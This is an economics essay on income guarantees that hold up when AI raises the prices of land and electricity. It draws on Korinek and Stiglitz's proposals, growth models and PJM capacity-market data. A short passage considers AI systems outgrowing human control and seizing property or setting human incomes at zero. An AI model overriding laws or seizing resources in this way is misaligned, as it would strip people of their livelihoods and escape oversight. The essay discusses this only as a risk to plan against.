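# Designing human income guarantees that hold up under AI-driven resource price shocks

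## What an income guarantee has to protect against

An income guarantee is a standing promise to give people money or goods, whatever they earn. State pensions and disability benefits are partial examples. The best-known general version is universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every member of a society. Artificial intelligence (AI) has increased interest in such schemes because most people live mainly on wages, which may no longer support them if machines can do the same work for less. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey the policies economists have proposed for an economy in which AI does every valuable task better than people. They expect wages to dwindle as a share of income in such an economy, and warn that most of the gains from growth may go to the few who own the machines.

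An income guarantee can fail even when every payment arrives in full and on time. If AI companies, or AI systems acting for themselves, bid for land and energy that people also need, prices may rise until the payments no longer cover ordinary living expenses. This can happen even while the economy is growing fast.

### A tenant on a fixed payment

Suppose a tenant receives $2,000 a month and spends all of it. Then her rent and electricity price double, the prices of the software and devices she buys halve, and nothing else changes. The figures are invented.

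| | Monthly cost before | Cost of the same things after |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $800 | $1,600 |
| Electricity | $100 | $200 |
| Software and devices | $200 | $100 |
| Food and everything else | $900 | $900 |
| Total | $2,000 | $2,800 |

Her income is still $2,000, but her real consumption, meaning the quantity of goods and services she obtains, has fallen. After paying for the same flat and the same electricity, she has $200 left, down from $1,100. Cheap software helps little because it can't replace housing.

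A price index condenses changes like these into one number. The Cleveland Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, explains that statisticians fix a basket of goods, work out its cost at the old prices and at today's, and divide the second by the first. Multiplying each item's ratio of new to old price by its share of the original spending, then adding the results, gives the same number. For the tenant, the sum is 0.40 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1, or 1.40, so her cost of living has risen by 40 per cent.

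An official price index is weighted by average spending, and the tenant's spending is not average. In the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), tenants' rent made up 7.7 per cent of the index in September 2026, electricity 2.5 per cent, and computers, phones and other information technology goods about 0.75 per cent. With those weights, the tenant's price changes would raise the national index by 9.8 per cent. Another 25.9 per cent of the index is "owners' equivalent rent", an estimate of what home owners would pay to rent their own homes. If that doubled too, the index would rise by 35.7 per cent. A payment tied to the index would therefore rise to between about $2,200 and $2,710, but the tenant needs $2,800. A home owner with no rent to pay would get the same increase, which would be well above the rise in their own costs.

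The problem is that some prices rose more than others. *What is inflation?*, an explainer from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, uses "inflation" only for a rise in the general price level, and calls a rise in some prices compared with others a relative price change. A large, sudden one is a relative price shock. Such a shock can also lead to inflation, since firms facing higher energy prices may pass the cost on until most prices have risen. But the two require different remedies. If every price had risen by 40 per cent, any reasonable index would have shown it, and raising payments by 40 per cent would have fully compensated every recipient. After a relative price shock, the right increase depends on what each person buys.

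Relative prices change a lot in ordinary times. Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed* reports that US college tuition has more than tripled since 1997, while the price of televisions has fallen by 98 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that petrol cost 37.4 per cent more in October 2026 than a year before, while used cars cost 3.3 per cent less.

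A good can become more expensive because AI needs the same inputs, even when AI also makes it easier to design and build. Data centres need memory chips, and Euronews' *AI demand keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026) describes price rises for laptops and smartphones as a side effect of the AI boom. Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* adds televisions and cars. In the US index, prices for computers and related equipment rose by about 5.8 per cent between July and October 2026.

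Economists call the price of an input, such as labour, land, energy or computing power, a factor price. Wages are factor prices, and so is much of a city rent, since the tenant pays for the site as well as the building. Well-located city land is a non-reproducible resource, meaning that investment cannot expand its supply, or can do so only very slowly. Memory chips are different because manufacturers can respond to a shortage by building more factories. When a non-reproducible resource becomes scarce, its owner collects a resource rent, which is income beyond what it takes to bring the resource into use. This is another difference from general inflation, because the tenant's extra $800 a month in rent is income to someone, and a government could tax it.

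Whether AI would push up resource rents is disputed. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), for example, derives conditions under which they fall.

### The proposal of 2017

The idea of designing an income guarantee around scarce resources, with AI as the rival bidder, goes back to one page near the end of a December 2017 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* sets out how societies might compensate workers whom machines replace, and most of it concerns wages, taxes and patents. In the last section before the conclusion, which they introduce as "somewhat more speculative", Korinek and Stiglitz consider what would happen if AI systems outgrew human control and took part in the economy on their own behalf.

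Korinek and Stiglitz treat autonomous AI systems as a second population that needs resources to maintain itself and multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," as Korinek later put it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. At first people benefit, because the machines are productive and most of the scarce things they need, such as silicon, matter little to anyone else. Later the machines become numerous enough to compete for land and energy, and prices rise beyond the reach of people with little to sell. On their account, the human population could shrink without anyone starving, if more and more people decided they could not afford to raise children at such prices. Prices could rise this way even if the machines had no purposes of their own, since a company buying electricity for its data centres also bids against households.

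Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that anyone could halt AI progress in time, and propose three ways to live with it. In the first, people keep the scarce resources they already own, but the law forbids transferring them. Someone who owns the land she lives on can keep using it whatever its price. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result a human "reservation" in an economy dominated by AI.

The second device, for energy, is a permanent usage right that would entitle a household to a stated quantity in each period, free or at a fixed price. The household would need this right because energy, unlike land, is gone once used.

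The third is money. People would receive an income equivalent to those flows, adjusted regularly "to keep pace with factor prices". If the right is to 300 units of electricity a month, the equivalent income is 300 times the current price. A recipient can always buy the 300 units, but may prefer to use 200 and spend the rest on something else. Song notes that, in general, cash leaves the recipient at least as well off, in her own judgment, as goods of equal cost that she cannot resell, while direct provision is the cheapest way to ensure that everyone consumes some minimum.

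The ban on sales is the most intrusive part, and Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons for thinking people would otherwise sell. First, owners may be less patient than buyers. Suppose the use of a plot is worth $10,000 a year forever. The plot is worth $200,000 today (10,000 divided by 0.05) to an owner who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, and $500,000 to a buyer who discounts it at 2 per cent, so both want the deal at any price in between. Second, an AI system may earn more from the resource than a person can. If the buyer can get $20,000 a year out of the plot, it is worth $1 million to that buyer, who can then make an offer the owner will find even harder to refuse.

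Economists usually assume that a sale both parties want benefits both. A seller who invested the full price in something that rose as fast as rents would lose nothing, but one who spent it would end up in the tenant's position, as would her children, who never agreed to the sale. The case for a ban rests on protecting these later generations. Korinek and Stiglitz argue for a ban "for the future of humanity" and do not claim that it would make every seller better off.

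A ban on selling does nothing for people with nothing to sell, though. Korinek and Stiglitz's premise is that humans own some of the scarce factors. Humans do collectively, but the tenant owns none, so someone would first have to give her a share. Korinek (2018), a set of conference slides titled *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes the reservation as an "allocation of restricted property rights to humans", which at least suggests handing rights out. The slides also call the cash option a "subsistence income", which could be much less than an income equal in value to a share of the world's land and energy. Both texts set out the principle of a guarantee but leave nearly all of its design open, including the quantities, who would pay and how much it would cost.

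Korinek and Stiglitz state their biggest assumption in a footnote. All three devices presuppose that superintelligent AI systems do not use their powers to override the property rights in question. In an earlier note, they compare people trying to enforce ownership against a far more intelligent party to a two-year-old asserting property rights over adults. Growiec and colleagues likewise argue that AI systems able to seize the economy would set human incomes as they pleased, possibly at zero, and that redistribution policy would no longer matter. An income guarantee can therefore help people who are outbid for resources only while the law still holds, and it offers no defence against AI systems that seize property.

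### Dividend funds

Other writers have proposed a fourth device, in which people own a share of whatever gains value. One version is a dividend fund, a publicly owned investment fund that pays cash to residents or citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wanted governments to tax capital rather than labour and use the money "to directly distribute ownership and wealth to citizens". Economists have taken up a similar idea called universal basic capital, which gives each person a right to a share of capital income, through a public fund or direct holdings.

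Growiec and colleagues favour giving people a share of capital, partly because it grows with the capital stock and needs no index, whereas a basic income fixed in money terms soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. They also expect physical capital such as chips and robots to limit growth once AI can do all cognitive work, so that nearly all income goes to its owners. If that forecast is right, a share of capital would be the best asset a person could hold.

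How well the fund protects the tenant depends on what it owns. An asset is a hedge if it gains value when something its owner must buy gets more expensive. A house, for example, is a hedge against rent for the person who lives in it. A fund that owned city land and power stations would hedge her rent and electricity bill fairly directly. A fund that owned shares in AI companies would protect her only if their profits rose at least as fast as her costs. They might, but nothing in the design ensures it, and higher power prices could well reduce a company's profits in the same year that they raise her bill.

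### Four questions for every guarantee

The devices look more alike once someone has to write the rules. Governments have long run versions of most of them for reasons unrelated to AI, and asking the same four questions about each case makes them comparable.

1. What does the rule tie the payment to? Indexation, a rule that changes a payment automatically when a stated price or index changes, can follow consumer prices, wages, total output or the price of one resource. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) works out what several of these choices mean as AI shifts income away from labour. Benefits that follow output keep their share of the economy. Benefits that follow wages shrink relative to output whenever labour's share of income shrinks. Benefits that follow consumer prices also fall behind a growing economy, although recipients can still buy what they bought before. That last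 result holds in a model with a single private consumption good, where no relative price shock among the things people buy can occur. Timing counts as well. If officials adjust the tenant's payment once a year and her costs jump just after an adjustment, she is $800 short for twelve months, or $9,600 in all.

2. Who bears the cost when prices rise? Under a fixed payment it is the recipient. Under a usage right at a fixed price, either the supplier forgoes the higher price or the state makes up the difference. A payment tied to factor prices grows most expensive exactly when the resource is scarce, which is dangerous for a government with no matching income. Korinek and Stiglitz offer a way out: the gains from a resource in fixed supply can bear a tax without any loss of production, because the owner cannot respond by making less of it. A guarantee that drew on such a tax would collect more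 in the years when it owed more.

3. Who can change the rule? Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to resist indexing a basic income and to lobby for one that grows more slowly than their own revenue. This is a form of capture, in which those who pay for a guarantee, administer it or trade in it bend it to their own advantage. It need not take a public repeal. A new basket for the index or a skipped adjustment would do, and recipients might take years to notice.

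4. Can the recipient sell the claim, or lose it? An inalienable right is one its holder may not sell, pledge or give away. Korinek and Stiglitz want that restriction for land, and Growiec and colleagues want it for shares in universal basic capital, which they say would stop reducing inequality if people could trade or accumulate them. The restriction has a price, because someone who cannot pledge an asset cannot borrow against it in an emergency, and communities that have lived under such rules have found ways around them. People can also lose a claim they never sold, by moving abroad, by failing a new eligibility test, or because a legislature has spent the fund.

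## When AI would make necessities dearer

These designs would matter little if AI made everything people need cheaper. Housing and energy might instead get dearer, because the number of machines can grow while the amount of land is fixed. Whether this would make people poorer depends on how easily producers can use less land and on who gets the money that automation saves.

### How machine labour raises land rents

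Korinek and Stiglitz begin with a machine that can do exactly what a worker does, so adding one to the economy is like adding a worker. The machine's owner collects the value of what it produces, but labour is now slightly more plentiful relative to other inputs, so wages fall a little and the owners of those inputs gain. They prove that the loss and the gain are equal. If output is F(K, L), where K is capital and L counts humans and machines together, then L × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0. The first term is the fall in the existing wage bill when one unit of labour is added, and the second is the rise in what capital earns. The result requires constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, and it also holds if K stands for land.

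Whether wages recover depends on whether the supply of the other input can grow too. High returns on factories and tools attract investment until each worker, human or machine, has as much equipment as before, and wages can then return to their old level. Human wages would become a vanishing share of total income, but workers would be no poorer than they were. If a resource that cannot be reproduced, such as land, limits production, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that real wages fall and the resource's owners "absorb all the rents".

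Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that

output = A × (human labour + machine labour)^0.8 × land^0.2

where A stands for the state of technology. In a competitive market each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Labour as a whole then receives 80 per cent of income and land 20 per cent. The wage is proportional to A × (land ÷ labour)^0.2, and the rent on a plot to A × (labour ÷ land)^0.8.

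If machines raise the total amount of labour tenfold, the wage falls to 10^−0.2, or 0.63, of its old level, and land rent rises by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3. If better technology then raises A by a factor of 1.58, a day's work buys as many goods as it did at the start. But land becomes more productive too, so its rent rises to ten times its original level.

| | At the start | Ten times the labour | Ten times the labour and better technology |
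|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 631 | 1,000 |
| Human wages | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Earnings of machines | 0 | 454 | 720 |
| Land rent | 20 | 126 | 200 |

Workers' wages in the last column buy as many goods as before, but land has become ten times as expensive. A worker who spends a quarter of her income on land, mostly through her rent, and keeps doing so can therefore afford the same goods but only a tenth as much land. If her standard of living is proportional to goods^0.75 × land^0.25, a common assumption, it falls to 0.1^0.25, or 0.56, of what it was. She is about 44 per cent poorer, although the economy has grown tenfold.

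Even that figure holds only if she can move somewhere smaller or further out. To keep buying exactly what she bought before, she would need 3.25 times her income. Korinek and Stiglitz describe how this adjustment might look in a city, with rich owners taking the desirable places near the centre while workers rent cheaper housing at the edge and commute for longer.

The formula keeps land's share of income at 20 per cent whatever happens, which real economies may not do. The share stays constant because the formula sets the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily producers can replace one input with another, at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same tenfold rise in labour would cut the wage to 13 per cent of its old level and raise land's share of income from 20 to 71 per cent. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that innovation would counteract this, because the larger land's share becomes,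 the more profitable it is to invent ways of using less land. In the long run, all innovation would aim at saving land, and growth would be only as fast as those inventions allowed.

### Humans and machines as two populations

In the worked example, machines are property and their earnings go to people. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) instead models Korinek and Stiglitz's second population, machines that keep what they earn, using a production function of the same form as the one above. Each population, human or machine, grows when its members get more than their upkeep and shrinks when they get less.

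People gain at first because a machine that produces more than its own upkeep leaves a surplus, which can support more humans than the land could without machines. If land's exponent is 0.2, the model reaches that point when a machine produces 1.25 times as much as a human per unit of upkeep. Who gets the surplus depends on who owns the land. If humans own all of it, they receive all the rent on top of their wages, while machines earn just enough to keep running. The machines might even be legally free, or "emancipated but broke", as Korinek puts it. If machines own the land, the positions are reversed.

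Machine productivity then keeps rising, and both the value of human labour and the number of humans shrink towards zero. Korinek proves that this happens unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Humans keep all the property, and machines never acquire any.
- Machines have no use for the scarce inputs that go into the things people consume.
- Machines need some good that only human labour can help to make.

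The inalienable land rights that Korinek and Stiglitz proposed would partly meet the first condition. Horses are an example of what can happen when none of the three holds, since they owned no land and tractors could run without them. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, recalls that horses lived in symbiosis with people for centuries, until tractors made them useless on farms.

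In Korinek's model, an economy in which machines produce only for one another is coherent. He rejects the common objection that it would collapse for lack of customers, because machines that buy electricity, chips and repairs are customers. Such an economy could even seem to be booming, because the things machines use get cheaper faster than the things people consume. Growth would therefore be fast when measured by the machines' basket of goods and slow when measured by people's.

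### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones that appear. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to stay alive, and a two in three chance that this will happen within 100 years. These odds are personal judgements and don't come from a model.

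Barnett's short-run argument is that AI workers may multiply faster than the equipment they need. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. Barnett gives this argument little weight because AI systems could also help to build railways and speed up invention. He also thinks wages may well rise for many years after AGI arrives.

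In the long run, he argues, innovation must slow down, because productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once it slows, each additional AI worker adds to the demand on a fixed supply of land and energy, and wages fall much as they did when populations grew before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, if wages dropped below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. With AI workers in the market, wages can fall to the cost of running one of them, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

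However, automation has raised wages enormously over the past two centuries. *The Economics of Transformative AI* gives the usual explanation, that machines and technology advanced much faster than the population grew, so human labour became the bottleneck and wages rose. This history offers little reassurance if AGI removes the bottleneck. It is more reassuring about AI that still needs people for some tasks, because such AI works like other capital and makes the remaining human work more valuable. Much of the disagreement over wages is therefore about whether and when machines will be able to do the last few tasks.

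Another objection appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI system gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the person cooks meals and sells them. But the person still earns no more than the price of one meal an hour. If a day's food and shelter cost as much as 20 meals, an eight-hour day will not pay for them. Barnett makes the point that trade can benefit people without earning them enough to live on, as does Korinek in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, an interview for an American think tank.

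A more promising reply is that people will go on wanting things from other people. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Philip Trammell, of the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University, what would stay scarce. Imas suggested what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. The sector extends beyond performers such as ballet dancers. A doctor, for example, might leave all the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to machines and still earn a good living by giving patients the news in person.

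Imas offered some evidence from an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print by a human than for one by AI. When he told bidders that 500 copies existed, the price of the human print dropped a lot and the price of the AI print did not change. He takes this to mean that people had been paying for a connection with the artist. A single experiment on art prints is weak evidence about whole economies, and Imas says that nobody has the data to forecast how large the relational sector will be.

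Trammell expects the share of spending on services performed by humans to stay small. He suggests that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have wrongly predicted that automation would leave people spending nearly all their money on singers, since they can use only so many horses, yurts and bowls of yogurt. Manufacturers instead invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers' share of spending has remained negligible. Trammell expects machines to keep inventing new products, though he says it could go either way.

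Wages matter here because higher rents hurt only people whose incomes fail to keep up. If wages had risen tenfold along with output in the worked example, the worker could have kept her home and bought ten times as much of everything else. Barnett is forecasting wages and does not predict that people will starve. He expects that dividends, government support or charity could keep them comfortable. People would then depend on what those payments can buy, and in his own illustration of the long run, computers compete for the land that grows food.

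### Why resources might stay affordable

The main evidence against resources becoming expensive is their small share of the world's income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel put the share going to owners of natural resources at about 5 per cent, much lower than in the distant past. They see few signs of a rebound and think the share "may stay low for a long time". If they are right, most of the gains from AI will go to the owners of machines. Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but their model has no land, so it can't be used to predict what would happen to rents.

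Wages are less likely to collapse when resources earn a small share of income. If land's exponent in the worked example were 0.05 and labour's 0.95, ten times the labour would cut wages by only 11 per cent, and a 12 per cent improvement in technology would restore them. But the rent on a plot of land would still end up ten times as high, because the economy would have grown tenfold and the same amount of land would still earn 5 per cent of income. A flat resource share has been harmless in the past because the supply of most resources grew and wages rose along with output. AI could stop wages from rising with output even if resource owners' share of income never grew.

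The figure also leaves out much of what the tenant pays for. Trammell and Patel say in a footnote that the share is much higher if it includes urban land, which is valuable mainly because other people are nearby.

They do have a more specific reason to think ordinary housing will stay affordable. A cheap house isn't useful for making computers, robots or energy, and it isn't a luxury. The very rich might bid up the world's most beautiful beach, but they will have no interest in the million or so family homes around Kansas City. Land in general isn't scarce either, since the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel present this as bad news for home owners, whose main asset won't gain from the AI boom, but it is good news for tenants.

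It rests partly on their expectation that being close to other people will matter less. This is hard to reconcile with Imas's view of what stays scarce. If the remaining well-paid work consists of serving people face to face, then places with many people should stay expensive, and a tenant who moves to cheap land in Montana might find no one there to hire her.

New supply is the other reason for optimism, though it applies more to energy than to city land. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that AI might remove resource constraints one after another, much as earlier innovation seems to have spared the world from running short of fossil fuels. People use well under 1 per cent of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun, so supply could grow enormously in the long run. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, describe how a larger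 human population has to share limited resources among more people but also produces more ideas. A population of AI researchers would likewise compete for resources while producing new ideas.

The optimists and Barnett are closer than they seem, because they mostly disagree about timing. Trammell and Patel write that the resource share will presumably reach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. An income guarantee also has to work over shorter periods. Economists would consider a five-year electricity shortage temporary if new power stations then ended it, but households would have to pay their bills every month until those stations opened.

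### Where the saved money goes

Song considers how consumers respond when automation makes some goods very cheap, whereas the earlier arguments concern what machines need. If a family spends half as much on software, entertainment and household goods, it has more to spend on housing, and so does every other family bidding for the same homes. But if lower prices lead the family to buy far more of the cheap goods, it has less left for housing.

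Song's model has an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either use directly or turn into the automated good. The central result is

p × S = (β ÷ γ) × (M − q × X)

The left side is the total rent on the fixed good, which is its price p times its quantity S. M is the economy's stock of the basic resource, q is the amount needed to make one unit of the automated good, and X is the number of units people buy. So q × X is total real spending on automated goods, and M − q × X is what remains for direct use. The weights β and γ are how much people value the fixed good and the basic resource.

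People in the model always split what they don't spend on automated goods between the fixed good and the basic resource in the ratio β to γ. Total spending on the fixed good is therefore β ÷ γ times the amount of the basic resource in direct use. Since the quantity of the fixed good, S, cannot change, any extra spending on it only raises its price, which gives the equation. Rents rise with automation if and only if total real spending on automated goods falls.

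Suppose M is 100, β equals γ, and people initially spend 40 on automated goods, so rent is 60. Automation then halves the cost of those goods.

| Change in the quantity people buy | Spending on automated goods | Total rent on the fixed good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 30 | 70 |
| Twice as much | 40 | 60 |
| Three times as much | 60 | 40 |

Which row applies depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. Song measures this by curvature, the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. At a curvature of 1, doubling consumption halves the value of the next unit. In an economy of identical people, rents rise with automation if the curvature is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. Song solved the model for curvatures of 0.6, 1 and 1.8. As automation advanced, the price of the fixed good fell by 3.7 units in the first case, did not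 change in the second and rose by 7.1 in the third. The parameters are invented, so only the direction of each change is meaningful.

Food probably has a high curvature, because people can eat only so much. The curvature for AI services is not yet known, and it depends on the question Imas and Trammell disagreed about. If machines keep inventing new kinds of goods, people may never tire of them, and by Song's reasoning they will then spend their money on those goods rather than on housing.

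A resource in fixed supply may also lose its value. In an extension of the model, Song holds the stock of computing power constant while technology makes each unit more effective. When people want only a fixed amount of output, the rent on the stock falls from 64 to almost nothing. When computing power puts a hard limit on how much anyone can produce, and demand stays high enough to reach that limit, the rent rises from 446 to 607. For decades the market for computing resembled the first case. Trammell describes Moore's law, the long decline in the cost of computation, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. Recently the market has looked more like the second case. Patel noted in the June 2026 interview that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since.

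In Song's model, moving money from one group to another raises the price of the fixed good if the recipients spend more of an extra dollar on it than the payers would have. Tenants short of space may well do so, and part of their income guarantee would then go to their landlords as higher rent.

The model, however, leaves out what worries Korinek and Stiglitz. In its basic version, producing the automated good uses none of the fixed good, so data centres occupy no land and robots need no sites. Once they do, heavy spending on automated goods could push rents up, because every additional AI service would require more land and power. Song has shown that cheap automation need not shift consumers' spending into rents, but the result does not cover the case where AI production also competes for land and power.

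### What each side would have to observe

The two accounts make opposite predictions about how an AI boom would affect rents on scarce resources. As real spending on automated goods grows, these rents should fall according to Song's basic model, but they should rise if machines compete with people for the resources. Researchers could test this by comparing cities or regions where AI activity grew at different speeds, as Song suggests. They would need more than sales figures, because the model depends on the resources that go into automated goods, and falling prices for those goods can hide a large increase in use.

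If AI is making necessities dearer, rents and energy prices should rise faster than ordinary incomes for longer than it takes to build new supply. For electricity, the increase would have to last after new power stations and lines open. Household bills near data centres are the natural place to start looking, since homes and data centres draw on the same grid. For housing, ordinary neighbourhoods offer the best evidence. Korinek's 2018 slides list expensive land in Silicon Valley among the signs that fit his model, but well-paid engineers and strict limits on building would produce high prices there too. Rents rising in Kansas City without an influx of people would be much harder for Trammell and Patel to explain.

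The optimists' case depends on supply responding and on the resource share, including urban land, staying low. Even 20 years of both would be consistent with Barnett's long-run argument, because he expects technology to outpace scarcity for a while. Healthy wages in 2045 would not refute his forecast for that date either, because he gave it only a one-in-three chance.

Economists could use national accounts to check whether machines are absorbing more of what the economy produces. Using US figures for the second quarter of 2018, Korinek counted consumption, 68 per cent of GDP, as human absorption and investment, 18 per cent, as machine absorption, and split government spending between the two. A steady shift from consumption to investment would be a warning, although investment also builds homes and hospitals. The measure also misses a lot of machine absorption, because accountants treat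 most of what companies spend on running their machines as a business expense and don't count it in GDP.

The biggest gap in knowledge is about demand. Imas told Patel that economists lack estimates of how much more people buy as automated goods get cheaper, and called for a "Manhattan Project for data". Without those estimates, no one can say whether the curvature in Song's model is above or below 1 for the goods that AI is making cheap.

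## Data centres and household electricity bills, 2024 to 2026

The best-documented case so far of AI raising the price of a necessity comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity markets for about 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM also pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. These payments rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day in the year from June 2024 to $269.92 in the following year. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, states that the state's average bills rose by between 17 and 20 per cent in 2025 and names these payments as one of the causes.

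### Paying for demand that does not exist yet

Some power stations run only on the hottest or coldest days and can't earn enough from the electricity they sell. Capacity payments, which stations receive for being available, are meant to keep them open and to encourage new ones. PJM sets the payments by auction, normally three years ahead, and buys enough capacity to meet forecast peak demand plus a reserve.

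Most data centres enter that forecast because local utilities tell PJM which large customers they expect. A data centre can therefore raise the price years before it uses any electricity, and even if nobody ever builds it.

The auction rules make the price very sensitive to a small shortage. In the version Lahvis and colleagues illustrate, PJM pays the maximum price if it can get only 99 per cent of the capacity it wants, half the maximum at 101.5 per cent, and nothing at 106 per cent. Suppose the maximum is $300, PJM wants 100 units, and owners offer 103 units whatever the price. The price is then $100. If expected data centres raise the target by 4 per cent, to 104 units, the same 103 units are only just over 99 per cent of the target, and the price almost triples to $298.

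Every plant selected in the auction gets the same price, including plants built decades ago. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that only 7 per cent of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments up to 2033 would support new supply. Some of the rest keeps old plants from closing, but much of it resembles a resource rent, in that owners receive it because capacity is scarce.

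New suppliers have been slow to enter the market despite high prices. A data centre can be running within two or three years, but new gas plants in PJM have taken an average of 7.4 years to go from application to grid connection agreement. Turbine makers have long backlogs, and estimates of the cost of a large gas plant have risen from less than $1,500 per kilowatt, for plants due to open in 2026 and 2027, to about $3,000. PJM's last two auctions each fell 5.6 percentage points short of its 20 per cent reserve target. PJM blames the first shortfall on the surge in data centre demand and on supply-chain delays.

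### From the auction to the bill

PJM charges each electricity supplier the auction price multiplied by its customers' share of peak demand, and the supplier passes the cost on. Liu (2026) reports in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9 as a delay request waits* that this share depends on how much electricity those customers use during the grid's five busiest summer hours.

Suppose the tenant from the first section, whose electricity cost $100 a month, lives in PJM and uses 2 kilowatts in those hours. Leaving out minor adjustments, her yearly charge is 0.002 megawatts × the auction price × 365 days. At a price of $28.92, she pays $21 a year, or $1.76 a month. At $269.92 she pays $16.42 a month, and at the prices set in the three auctions since then she pays about $20. This raises her monthly bill from $100 to about $118, although she uses no more electricity.

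New Jersey buys power on behalf of households that don't choose a supplier. Its contracts cover the risk of higher electricity prices but generally not the risk of higher capacity prices. This saved money while the region had spare power plants, but it left those households exposed to higher capacity prices once the surplus disappeared. A long-term contract at a fixed capacity price would have protected them.

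### How much of the increase is due to data centres?

In the first seven months of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour, up from $79.57 a year earlier, according to Utility Dive (2026). Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $10.48 of the 2026 figure, or 9 per cent, to data centres. For a household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month, that would be about $7. Even if data centres had added nothing in 2025, the $10.48 would account for only 28 per cent of the increase.

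That figure includes only the capacity charge. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres have also made electricity itself and its transmission more expensive.

The monitor compares each auction's result with what it would have been without data centres in the demand forecast. For the year from June 2026, including data centres raised total charges by 82.1 per cent but the capacity bought by only 0.7 per cent. Nearly all of the increase in charges therefore came from a higher price.

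| Year from June | Price per megawatt per day | Total charges | Part attributed to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

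A price cap applied from the second auction on, so further demand could hardly raise the actual price, while the price in the comparison without data centres could still rise. The falling share therefore does not mean that data centres matter less. Without the cap, the share would have been about 74 per cent in both the second and third auctions, based on the monitor's figures.

Households pay only part of the $29.4 billion, since businesses and the data centres themselves also pay. The monitor's comparison also assumes that the supply of power plants would have been the same without data centres. If owners had never expected data centres, some would probably have closed old plants, making capacity more expensive than the comparison suggests.

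Utility Dive reported that data centres not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in charges that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction. These charges were based on forecast demand, and such forecasts have a mixed record. In the summer of 2025, large new users drew 14 and 12 per cent more power than forecast in two of PJM's zones, but none of the predicted extra demand appeared in three others.

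In the autumn of 2026, utilities lowered their demand forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts to fill its shortfall, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that it might now need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the lower forecasts prove right, customers will have paid prices raised by an expected shortage that mostly did not happen.

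### Why other studies find smaller effects

Some analysts blame PJM more than the data centres. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on energy and data centres and offers the rebuilt model only to paying clients, so the figure is hard to check. But PJM's rules clearly affect the price. For the auction in which the price rose ninefold, PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the capacity it could count.

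The two explanations are compatible. When capacity is just short of the target, either removing some data centres or lowering the target would bring the price down a lot. The data centres and the target can therefore each account for most of the same increase, so adding the $12 billion to the monitor's $29.4 billion would count part of it twice.

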